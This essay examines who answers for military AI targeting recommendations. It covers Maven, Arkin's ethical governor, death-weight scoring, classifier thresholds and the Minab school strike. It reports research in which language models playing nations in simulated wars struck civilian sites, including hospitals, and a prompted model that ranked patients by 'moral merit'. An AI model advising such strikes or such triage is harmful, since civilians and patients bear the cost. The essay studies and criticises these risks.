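# Accountability for the Ethics of Military AI Recommendations

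## What are military AI decision systems, and who could answer for their advice?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action, sometimes as a ranked list. A person makes the formal decision and may accept, change or reject the recommendation. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software to the 1970s, when it ran on complex decision trees. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from many examples, has since widened the uses of these systems. They now pick out vehicles in satellite images, summarise intercepted radio traffic and propose targets.

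In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform of this kind, had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same conference Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. Both men were promoting the system, and "helped" could cover anything from finding a target to storing its coordinates. Even if they greatly overstated its role, officers are approving many strikes in which software plays some part, and some of the advice they receive will be morally questionable. Whether anyone can answer for that advice, and how much responsibility falls on the people who build the software, work with it or command its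 use, depends first on what the software does and where people are involved.

### Advice and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system, by contrast, presents relevant information or proposes options, according to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross. Holland Michel writes that these systems do not "make" decisions, though they often influence them significantly.

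How much these systems influence a decision depends a good deal on the type of output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang's *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) sorts systems by whether they describe, predict or prescribe, and notes that many do more than one. In the ICRC's examples, a descriptive output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a more ambitious one gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank, labels it a threat and lists long-range artillery as the best response. The second output includes a recommendation about what someone ought to do, and the ICRC urges particular caution with tools that predict or prescribe.

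Wood and colleagues similarly distinguish processing intelligence from nominating targets. Their examples include an audio tool from the company Primer, which translates and summarises Russian speech, and Lavender, an Israeli system that scores individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Both kinds of system can make the same mistakes, but a system that nominates targets lets people hand over the most serious part of the work, deciding who might live or die. Wood and colleagues think autonomous weapons may raise this worry less, and that the worry with the more constrained ones is mostly whether they work reliably. If they are right, a human decision-maker does not make advisory systems the morally easier case.

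The boundary between decision systems and autonomous weapons is also less clear than the definitions suggest. According to the ICRC's report, the same target-recognition software could serve an analyst today and steer an autonomous weapon later. And if a person approves every recommendation without reading it, the system differs little from an autonomous weapon. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Many writers on military AI therefore ask for *meaningful human control*, in which people understand the system and can change what it does, rather than only giving formal approval.

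Official descriptions tend to cover only the formal part of human control. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a 2026 release from the Department of War (the renamed US Department of Defense), announces software agents that scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options within seconds. According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This describes who gives the order, but not how much thought goes into it. Nadibaidze and colleagues are sceptical on that point, writing that having a human in the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement.

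### One recommendation, from sensor to strike order

In a hypothetical case, a rocket launcher stands beside an apartment block, and a decision-support system ranks three options for the officer in charge: strike now, wait 40 minutes, or do not strike. Public accounts of Maven indicate roughly how such a ranking would reach the officer and whose work it would contain.

The process begins when a computer-vision model finds a mobile missile launcher in a satellite or drone image and marks it with a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how the US Army's detection algorithms look for these launchers, among other objects, and show detections in real time to the whole staff, including the artillery intelligence officer and the image analysts.

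Several organisations have already shaped the output by this point. A *designer* is anyone who builds the system, from the maker of the underlying model to the engineer who sets its thresholds. For Maven, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a US intelligence agency, took on the production of computer-vision models in 2022. The AI company Anthropic supplied the language model, Claude, which analysts can question in ordinary English. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the order in court. An *integrator* is the company or military office that fits a model into a working military system and its databases. For Maven, this is mainly the software company Palantir. The integrator's share in shaping the output is easy to overlook and probably large. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East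 fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources, and an outdated record in any one of them could put the wrong label on the apartment block even if every model worked as intended.

The *operator* is the trained analyst or soldier who works with the system and checks or passes on its recommendations. In Maven, human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, a process CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. CSIS also cites an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. The comparison is about efficiency and doesn't show how many mistakes each cell caught. With so few people, each remaining analyst is also responsible for far more of the result.

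The operator then moves from the target to the options. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the software compares the aircraft or weapons available for a strike by time to strike, distance and fuel. The launcher example goes a step further because its list includes holding fire. That step is small, given that a former Maven technology chief has said language models can help analysts develop possible courses of action, and Maven's map is meant to show civilian populations alongside friendly forces.

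*AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack. Before anyone fires, the staff need a legal assessment that covers, among other things, *distinction* (telling military objectives from civilian ones) and *proportionality* (weighing expected civilian harm against the military advantage). For the apartment block, the assessment would draw on a collateral damage estimate, which approximates the unintended casualties and destruction. The lawyer's role is advisory. *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, an account of targeting at the US European Command, says in effect that legal advisers neither approve nor disapprove. It leaves the final decision with the commander and calls that decision subjective.

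The *commander* is the officer with authority to order or approve the action. In the example, this officer sees three ranked lines on a screen, a legal opinion and perhaps an analyst's remark. After the order, staff can watch the effects through the same sensor feeds. A *feedback loop* exists when what they learn reaches the people who can correct the system. Without one, the information may stay in the operations room, and the designers may never hear that the building was full.

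### Responsible in which sense?

Suppose the commander strikes and residents die. "Who was responsible?" can then mean several things. Devitt (2022), writing on civilian harm caused by teams of humans and AI, takes a list of senses from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. Causal responsibility concerns what made the event happen: the missile, the order, the ranking, the label on the building, and also the crew who parked a launcher beside people's homes. Role responsibility concerns whose duty it was to do something, such as the analyst's duty to check the label. Legal responsibility concerns who is liable. Moral responsibility is a matter of being a fit target of blame or praise for the outcome. (The list also has virtue responsibility, meaning how trustworthy a person or organisation is.)

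A person is often responsible in one of these senses but not another. An analyst may have had a duty to check the label, carried it out with care, and still have helped to cause the deaths. On Devitt's account, a person is blameworthy only if their conduct was a significant cause of the harm and was faulty, whether by intention, recklessness (foreseeing the harm and doing nothing to prevent it) or negligence (never considering it). They must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and acted freely. Someone who was misinformed by others is not blameworthy, unless they kept themselves ignorant. So if the analyst's screen showed an empty building, and nothing gave reason to doubt it, either someone else is to blame or no one is. A *responsibility gap* occurs when blame seems due for a harm but no person meets the conditions for it.

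Accountability is a separate concept, although the list Devitt uses includes it under moral responsibility. A person or institution is accountable to another when it must explain its conduct to them and they can judge it and impose consequences. Someone can be accountable without being to blame. For example, a commander may have to account for the strike and be cleared by the inquiry. The reverse case is more troubling. An engineer may deserve blame for setting a threshold carelessly even though no inquiry has the power to call that engineer.

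The software itself can be responsible only in the causal sense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the states belonging to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular arms, have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. The ICRC holds that legal obligations and ethical responsibilities fall on moral agents, meaning human beings. These are statements of position, and the reasons for them differ with each sense of responsibility. The law of war binds the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and a court has no means of trying a program. The duty to see that software performs its function belongs to whoever assigned that function. Engineers can retrain or delete a model after a bad strike, but this is repair rather than punishment because the model has nothing to lose.

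Some systems now explain their outputs. Wood and colleagues note that Palantir advertises, for another of its products, a way to ask in plain English for clarification of an output. Producing an explanation is different from answering for advice, because somebody still has to check the explanation and the software faces no consequence if it is false.

Critics of collective blame say that an organisation cannot be a moral agent because it cannot feel guilt. Devitt acknowledges the dispute but still treats military organisations as morally responsible. This raises the question of why a program could not also bear blame without having feelings. The likeliest reply is that an army acts through people who understand reasons, can testify and can change its rules, while its institutions can pay compensation. The claim that machines cannot be morally responsible is still the most disputable part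 of the case against them, because it depends on capacities that present software lacks but a future system could conceivably have. The claim that they cannot be held accountable is stronger, because at present no tribunal can summon a program and no penalty would matter to it.

### What can be wrong with a recommendation

The launcher ranking could be morally questionable because of a factual error, a contestable value choice, or a true dilemma. Each requires a different discussion with different people.

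Factual error is the simplest case. The "launcher" is actually a crane lorry, or there are families in the block that the database lists as empty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. War tends to create such settings. The questions are then who should have known about the error and whether they could have. A bad outcome does not always reveal an error, though, because a careful forecast can turn out wrong. The option of waiting 40 minutes depends on predicting whether the crew will fire and whether residents will leave. CSET distinguishes forecasts of human behaviour from forecasts of things that follow physical laws, and considers some of the uncertainty about human behaviour impossible to remove.

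In other cases every fact is correct, and the system still ranks "strike now" first because somebody gave the speed of the strike more weight than the danger to the residents. People who agree on all the facts could reject that weighting, and more data would not settle their disagreement. The analyst may not know that anyone made this value choice.

Telling the two apart can take investigation. Devitt imagines engineers who spend most of their time teaching a system to recognise military targets and little on protected objects, so the system fails to detect civilians. When it misses a family, the operator sees what looks like a factual error, but the cause is a priority that a designer set, perhaps years earlier. Devitt also reports a similar argument by Neta Crawford about civilian deaths in general. Crawford distinguishes genuine accidents, systemic harm, and harm that commanders foresee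 and accept as military necessity, and argues that systemic harm is too often treated as accidental. Although Crawford classifies deaths rather than advice, bad advice could be misclassified in the same way, and the people who made the underlying choice would then avoid blame.

A *moral dilemma* is a choice in which every option sacrifices something that morally matters. Suppose the facts are right and everyone accepts the weights. Striking now may kill residents, waiting may give the crew time to fire, and holding fire leaves the people within the launcher's range exposed. One of these may be the best option, but it still involves a loss. No correction to the software would remove that loss, so it makes little sense to demand that the commander explain why anyone was harmed at all. It is reasonable to ask why the commander accepted this loss rather than another, what the commander knew at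 the time, and whether anybody looked for an option the system had not listed, such as warning the residents first.

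## How does a moral judgement get into a machine's recommendation?

The ranking in the launcher example (strike now, wait 40 minutes, do not strike) contains a moral judgement even if nobody on the design team thought of the work as moral. Such a judgement can get in by four main routes. Designers can write rules that forbid certain options, put numerical weights on the things at stake, or set the level of certainty at which software labels something a target. If the system includes a language model, the model's training and the instructions in its prompt also introduce values. Working systems probably combine several of these routes, and some routes make it much easier than others for an officer or an inquiry to find the judgement and the person who made it.

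### Rules that forbid options

The best-known design of this kind is the "ethical governor", a prototype that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech built in 2009 with US Army funding. They designed it for autonomous weapons, but it could also remove options from a list before an officer sees it.

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. It then checks these statements against two sets of stored rules, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. Obligations come from the mission's orders,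 such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and the governor also blocks the attack if no obligation applies. The software searches for a weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders only after the attack passes both checks.

In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The software found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

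A table in the software, which pairs five levels of military necessity with four levels of collateral damage, allowed that second outcome. At the lowest level of necessity it permits no collateral damage, and at the highest it permits even "high" damage. Arkin's team described the entries as purely hypothetical, so someone would have to supply real ones before any use. The rules also need a distance for "close to" a hospital and a degree of certainty for "target", which the design leaves for someone to set before each mission. The apparently absolute rules therefore contain several quantities that people could reasonably dispute. In the launcher case, a ban on strikes within 100 metres of an inhabited building would rule out the first option, while a ban within 20 metres might not.

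Deletions are also hard to notice unless the system reports them. Arkin's governor shows the operator which rule blocked an attack (a companion module, the "responsibility advisor", deals with who answers for overrides). An advisory system that didn't report what it had removed would give the officer a shorter list and no reason to question it.

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) raises a different objection. The governor is named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast, and the paper calls this comparison dangerously misleading because it overlooks a clash of interests. Roughly, the owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, since a runaway engine wrecks itself, but a losing army may want a looser one. The paper also warns that such controllers would regulate battlefield ethics ad hoc, away from public scrutiny and democratic control. This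 second objection seems the more serious one for accountability. Arkin's design requires two people to authorise any change to the rules that encode the law of war, which guards against casual tampering but does not let outsiders see the rules.

It is unclear whether any armed force adopted the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" after they hand in a project.

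### Weights in a score

Rules leave open which of the permitted options comes first. One way to rank them is to give each a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that destroying the launcher is worth 100 points. Striking now has a 90% chance of success and would kill 6 civilians on average. Waiting lowers the chance of success to 60%, because the crew may drive off, and lowers the expected deaths to 1, because most residents will have left. Holding fire scores zero. If *w* is the number of points the system subtracts for each expected death, the scores are:

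- strike now: 0.9 × 100 − 6*w* = 90 − 6*w*
- wait: 0.6 × 100 − *w* = 60 − *w*
- do not strike: 0

Striking now ranks above waiting when 90 − 6*w* is greater than 60 − *w*, which means when *w* is below 6. Waiting ranks above holding fire when *w* is below 60. When *w* rises above 15, the score for striking now drops below zero, and that option falls from second place to last, behind holding fire.

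| Weight on each death (*w*) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Strike now | Wait | Do not strike |
| 6 to 15 | Wait | Strike now | Do not strike |
| 15 to 60 | Wait | Do not strike | Strike now |
| Above 60 | Do not strike | Wait | Strike now |

The weight is easier to judge as an exchange rate between launchers and deaths. The certain destruction of the launcher offsets 100/*w* deaths, or about 17 when *w* is 6 and fewer than 2 when it is 60. An engineer who enters 5 because the rankings look sensible in testing has accepted 20 deaths per launcher, perhaps without realising it.

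The recommendation also depends on value choices other than *w*. Only the ratio between the weight and the launcher's value matters, so if someone doubles the launcher's value to 200 points, the advice changes at *w* = 12 and *w* = 120 instead. With *w* at 10, that change would return "strike now" to the top even though the weight on civilian lives stayed the same. Scoring "do not strike" at zero ignores the people the launcher may later hit. An average of 6 deaths could mean almost certainly 6 deaths or a one-in-ten chance of 60, which a commander might regard very differently.

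An error of fact can produce the same ranking as a low weight. With *w* at 10, waiting scores 50 points and striking now scores 30. If the database undercounts the residents and the estimate of deaths from an immediate strike falls to 3, striking now scores 60 and ranks first. An officer who sees only the ranking can't tell whether a low weight or an undercount put "strike now" at the top.

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, want commanders to set such weights themselves. The three US Air Force officers divide a decision into four steps: listing the options, listing the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each result is worth. They would give the first three mostly to machines and keep the fourth for people. In their example, a commander values sinking an enemy aircraft carrier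 at 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet at −500. That commander should be indifferent between sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two while losing two jets, since both score 1,000. A commander who strongly prefers one of these has entered the wrong numbers and should change them. The same check would work for the launcher. Few commanders would know whether 6 is a reasonable value for *w*, but commanders could say whether they would accept 17 dead residents for one launcher.

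This division of labour is less clean than it looks, because listing the options and deciding which results count are also partly moral tasks. A list that omits "warn the residents first" rules out that option before anyone can weigh it, and a system that tracks deaths but not destroyed homes gives the homes no weight. DeWees and colleagues allow some human input at these stages, but they also let commanders fix the weights in advance so that the system can run at machine speed. The system might then rank strikes in a city using weights that a commander approved for open desert.

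Alan Winfield, writing about robots in general, thinks the best protection against misuse is to hard-code a robot's ethical settings so that neither users nor support engineers can access them. In a targeting system, this would stop a commander from lowering *w* until the software gave the desired answer. But the designer would then set the exchange rate, and designers know least about the particular strike. Commanders seem better suited to set the weight, provided that somebody else can see when they change it.

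### The threshold of a classifier

A system can trade lives against military gain without assigning a score to lives. Classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, typically produce a number for how well a case fits a category. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system flags the case.

Suppose a system screens 10,000 people in a district, 100 of whom are lawful targets. It flags 90 of the targets. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 people, which is 495. The operator receives 585 flags, and only 90 (15%) are correct. Yet the maker could truthfully advertise that the system finds 90% of targets and classifies about 95% of people correctly.

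The result is poor because targets are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were lawful targets, the same software at the same threshold would flag 900 of them and 450 others, so two in three flags would be right. A threshold that looked acceptable in a test with many targets can therefore do badly in a place with few, even with the same software.

Raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags but misses more targets. A stricter setting might find 70 of the 100 targets and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, or 99 people. Then 70 of 169 flags would be right, about 41%. The looser setting finds 20 more targets but wrongly flags 396 more people, roughly 20 for each extra target. Whether that is tolerable depends on what follows a flag. It might be defensible if an analyst then spends a day on each name, but it is very hard to defend if the flag leads more or less directly to a strike.

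The threshold also implies a view about how bad each error is. If the classifier's output is an accurate probability, someone who considers a wrong flag *k* times as bad as a missed target should flag only people whose probability exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50% when *k* = 1 and 95% when *k* = 19. Conversely, a 10% threshold implies that a missed target is nine times as bad as a wrong flag, whether or not anyone involved believes that.

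In a case like this one, the designer would probably choose the first threshold during testing, and the integrator might adjust it to local data. A commander who demands more targets is in effect asking for a lower threshold. The operator may see only names with flags beside them.

Better displays are possible. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, includes mock-up screens for a submarine crew. A warning appears when the software cannot classify a vessel with enough confidence, and heat maps show which parts of the image contributed to each label. In the paper's example, a harpoon on a fishing boat has raised the software's confidence that the vessel is military, and the heat map lets the operator see the mistake.

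This would help with individual errors, but it wouldn't show the operator how many wrong flags the designers accepted for each target found. Somebody also chose the confidence level at which the warning appears. For the district above, it might be most useful to tell the operator that about 15 of every 100 flags at this setting are correct.

### What a language model brings with it

With a language model, there may be no weight or threshold to look up. Developers commonly adjust these models using people's ratings of their answers. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steerable Pluralism* that the single reward number in this training can reflect preferences only on average. The integrator then writes a prompt. The model's advice about air strikes can favour one trade-off over another even if neither the ratings nor the prompt mentions air strikes.

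Researchers can use a model's answers to estimate how it weighs one kind of error against another. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a method for emergency medicine in which researchers ask a model, in separate queries, how likely it is that a patient needs emergency care and what the patient should do. If the model put the probability at 20% and still recommended emergency care, its advice would make sense only if a missed emergency were at least four times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The researchers also compare a baseline prompt with seven others that state such a ratio in plain language, to see whether the advice changes to match. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so a military buyer could apply it to a targeting adviser whose maker keeps the details secret. But it assumes that the advice is based on the stated probability, and it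 is difficult to tell whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

Another approach is to put a model in a simulated war and count what it attacks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, six unnamed nations, all run by the same model, went through 14 turns of a crisis built around air power. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, ten per model in each of three regions.

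The legal measure counts strikes on purely civilian sites, because such strikes conflict with the principle of distinction. A second count covers strikes on "dual-use" sites such as railways and power plants, which may be lawful but need careful assessment. For the moral measure, Drinkall assigned each strike on a civilian or dual-use site an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average from three historical attacks of that type. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210.

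| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian site | Civilian-site strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Only LLaMA and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of strikes on civilian sites. The expected deaths per counted strike rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulations to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference to how often the models attacked civilian sites.

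Six nations taking three actions a turn over 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, so even LLaMA's strikes on civilian sites were little more than 1% of its actions, though even one deliberate attack on a hospital is too many. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and there is no human group for comparison. The models also played governments rather than advising an officer who could reject their advice. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave quite differently.

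Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a legal and moral risk profile. This should hold even if the particular numbers change, because it requires only that models differ, and at least two of these did. A procurement office that picks a model for its price or speed is therefore also making a moral choice, even though that choice doesn't appear in any rule, weight or threshold.

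### Copying the values of chosen people

A military could try to give a model the values of people it trusts, rather than accept the values the model already has. In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to do this for decisions with "no agreed upon right answer" (DARPA, 2022). Matt Turek, the programme's manager, explained that the usual ways of testing AI require people to agree on the right outcomes first. The test case is battlefield triage, in which medics with too little time and equipment decide whom to treat. According to DARPA (2023), some contractors measure the attributes that guide human decision-makers, others build algorithms to match those attributes, and another company evaluates the results.

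An early method used prompts to bring moral judgements into a model's recommendations. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who have behaved well. The researchers labelled the possible answers to each scenario as high or low on an attribute. A prompt then defines the attribute and describes how a person high or low on it decides. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. The model first recommended treating the thief because of the injuries. When prompted for high moral desert, it put the other patient first, citing greater "moral merit".

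Hu and colleagues measured how often a model picked the answer with the intended label. Without steering, Llama 2 13B matched the "high" labels 49% of the time and the "low" labels 51%, about what chance would produce. Steering prompts raised this to 80% and 76%. Asking the model repeatedly under both the high and the low prompt, then combining the answers in a weighted vote, raised it to 83% and 86%. With the same prompts and voting, Falcon 7B ended at 47% and 49%. These are old, small models, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. But the contrast suggests a lasting problem for integrators, who may unintentionally change a system's values if they replace the model and keep the prompt. The scores measure agreement with the researchers' labels and do not show that any answer was morally right.

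In the newer method, a formula makes the final choice instead of the model. Adams and colleagues have the model score every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, and the formula picks the option closest to a target profile. Suppose treating the thief scores 0.1 on merit and treating the other patient scores 0.9. With a target of 0.8, the formula picks the other patient (a distance of 0.1 against 0.7). With a target of 0.2, it picks the thief. When there are several attributes, the formula uses the straight-line distance across all of them and counts each equally, which is another value choice, though designers can substitute a different formula. The method helps accountability considerably because the target profile is a short list of numbers that an inquiry could read, although the scores still come from the model.

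*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on whether 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, trusted AI systems more when the systems were more like them. The team measured each person's tendencies on up to four attributes, including how far they favoured patients from their own unit, then showed them decisions by AI systems that matched those tendencies to varying degrees. Participants trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The effect on choices looks larger. When participants had to delegate to one of two systems, they chose the aligned one over the unsteered baseline 85% of the time. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the contractors, gives the same figure as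 a goal for the programme's second phase.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a related trial with medics in October 2025. According to its March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants reviewed decisions by a supposed lead medic and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The announcement gives no results.

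Turek (2024) defines trust in this programme as a person's willingness to delegate. That willingness can be measured, but it does not show whether the person ought to delegate. A medic who favours patients from the same unit may well prefer a system that does the same. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so a system that faithfully copies such a medic could give bad advice. Someone still has to decide whose values are worth copying, and a person needs to be accountable for that choice as much as for *w*.

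Close alignment may also protect less than it seems to. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that, when an agent's values differ from one's own, it is rational to hand over every kind of decision only if the alignment is nearly perfect. The launcher case shows why. An officer who gives each death a weight of 7 and a system that gives it a weight of 5 would agree about most strikes, but here the system ranks striking now first by 60 to 55, while by the officer's values waiting wins by 53 to 48. The paper also finds that a capable agent with somewhat different values can still be worth using when it can take on problems that its user can't. The result therefore counts against general delegation based on a good average score, but doesn't rule out all delegation. The programme is nevertheless moving towards wider delegation. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans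 Can Trust* (2026) describes the programme's extension to cybersecurity, and the company's other account gives "human-off-the-loop" delegation as an aim of the second phase.

### Should anyone call such software ethical?

Arkin's governor has "ethical" in its name, Hu and colleagues present language models as "ethical decision-makers", and Kitware uses the word in its publicity. Noel Sharkey argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that such language misleads people about what the machines do. He imagines a care-home owner who saves money by turning down the heating until the residents fall ill. A court then orders the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who required it made the moral decision.

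Sharkey makes the same point about a numerical variable that Arkin named "guilt". The machine relies on people to report apparent ethical violations, and each one raises the number. When the number reaches a limit, the weapon stops firing. Sharkey suggests that "weapons disabler" would be an accurate name and would not lead lawmakers to imagine a robot with a conscience.

Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), writing from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, worry in *Responsible (use of) AI* that terms like "ethical AI" and even "responsible AI" can suggest that the software is responsible for behaving ethically. They prefer to speak of the responsible *use* of AI. If an army calls its targeting software ethical, a bad recommendation can look like the machine's failure, and it becomes easier to overlook the people who set its threshold.

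The usual reply is that systems contain value choices whether or not anyone names them. A ranking by time, distance and fuel alone, the criteria in the Pentagon's Maven demonstrations, may look neutral, but it gives civilian deaths a weight of zero at that step. DeWees and colleagues warn that officers and institutions compromise themselves ethically if they let machines obscure the trade-offs in their own value models. On this view, avoiding moral language makes the problem worse, because people will probably examine a number less closely if they call it a "tuning parameter" than if they call it the value of a civilian life.

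A scoring program needs a number for *w* to run, and leaving it out has the same effect as entering zero. Some officers would say they decide each case on its particulars without assigning a value to lives. That is coherent for a person, whose decisions may fit no single value of *w*, but a scoring program cannot work this way. Designers can apply absolute prohibitions before scoring, as Arkin did, but the program must still rank the permitted options.

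Sharkey objects to calling the machine ethical, but designers can disclose the values they build into it without doing so. The launcher ranking could include a line stating that each expected civilian death counts for 10 points against 100 for the launcher, and naming the officer who approved the figure. That line would not imply that the software makes moral judgements of its own, and investigators would know whom to question first.

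## What happened when recommendations went wrong?

In three real cases, investigators or reporters have had to reconstruct who contributed what: the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026; Israel's use of the Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza; and the US Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot shootdowns are the best documented, because official bodies in two countries published findings. The Pentagon has investigated the Minab strike but has not released a report, and the Israeli military denies that Lavender does what reporters say it does.

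### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. A US military investigation held the United States responsible, according to preliminary findings that The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March. It found that American forces were attacking an Iranian base next door, which had once included the school building. Staff had announced that the school was closing because of the war. Many parents then had half an hour or less to collect their children before the first missile struck, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties.

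Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Iranian officials at first reported 168 deaths, but in April the Minab prosecutor lowered the total to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Early counts were unreliable partly because rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies. In July a letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) still put the toll at 175 or more and said that, if true, this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. A total of 156 or 157 seems best supported because it rests on names, although Airwars drew on many Iranian reports, so its count is not fully independent of the official one.

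The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many of the pupils came from families with close ties to the Revolutionary Guard, which used the base. That might explain the school's location, but the children were still civilians.

### A warning in the wrong database

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, says that an American analyst had noticed the school in 2019 and flagged changes at the site, which the US had classified as a naval facility. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the people who planned strikes never saw the remark. Staff reviewed the building several more times but never updated the database. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter (2026) that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

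The 2019 analyst saw the change and wrote it down, so is hard to fault. The later reviewers are harder to judge, because the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder, and anyone who checked the label against old pictures would have found a match. A published investigation could settle whether the reviewers had newer pictures and didn't look at them.

The databases had known faults. The official one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had described long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs both MIDB and MARS, and according to The New York Times, officers at US Central Command, the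 headquarters for the Middle East, used DIA data to create the coordinates for the strike. The agency is therefore an integrator in this case, and perhaps a more important one than Palantir.

Commanders may also have been warned. In July Zachary Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly prompted users to verify the intelligence again.

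US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

If the CNN account is right, the commanders can hardly blame others for misinforming them, because officers who dismiss an alert about old data come close to keeping themselves ignorant. But the account relies on anonymous sources and doesn't make clear how specific the warnings were. A commander learns less from an alert that appears on hundreds of targets than from one about a particular building.

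### What did the software contribute?

In March the first detailed reports blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. In this account, the base was a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and had probably been on a list that Central Command compiled over decades. AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed or failed to record satellite evidence of new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared even in Iranian business listings. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list.

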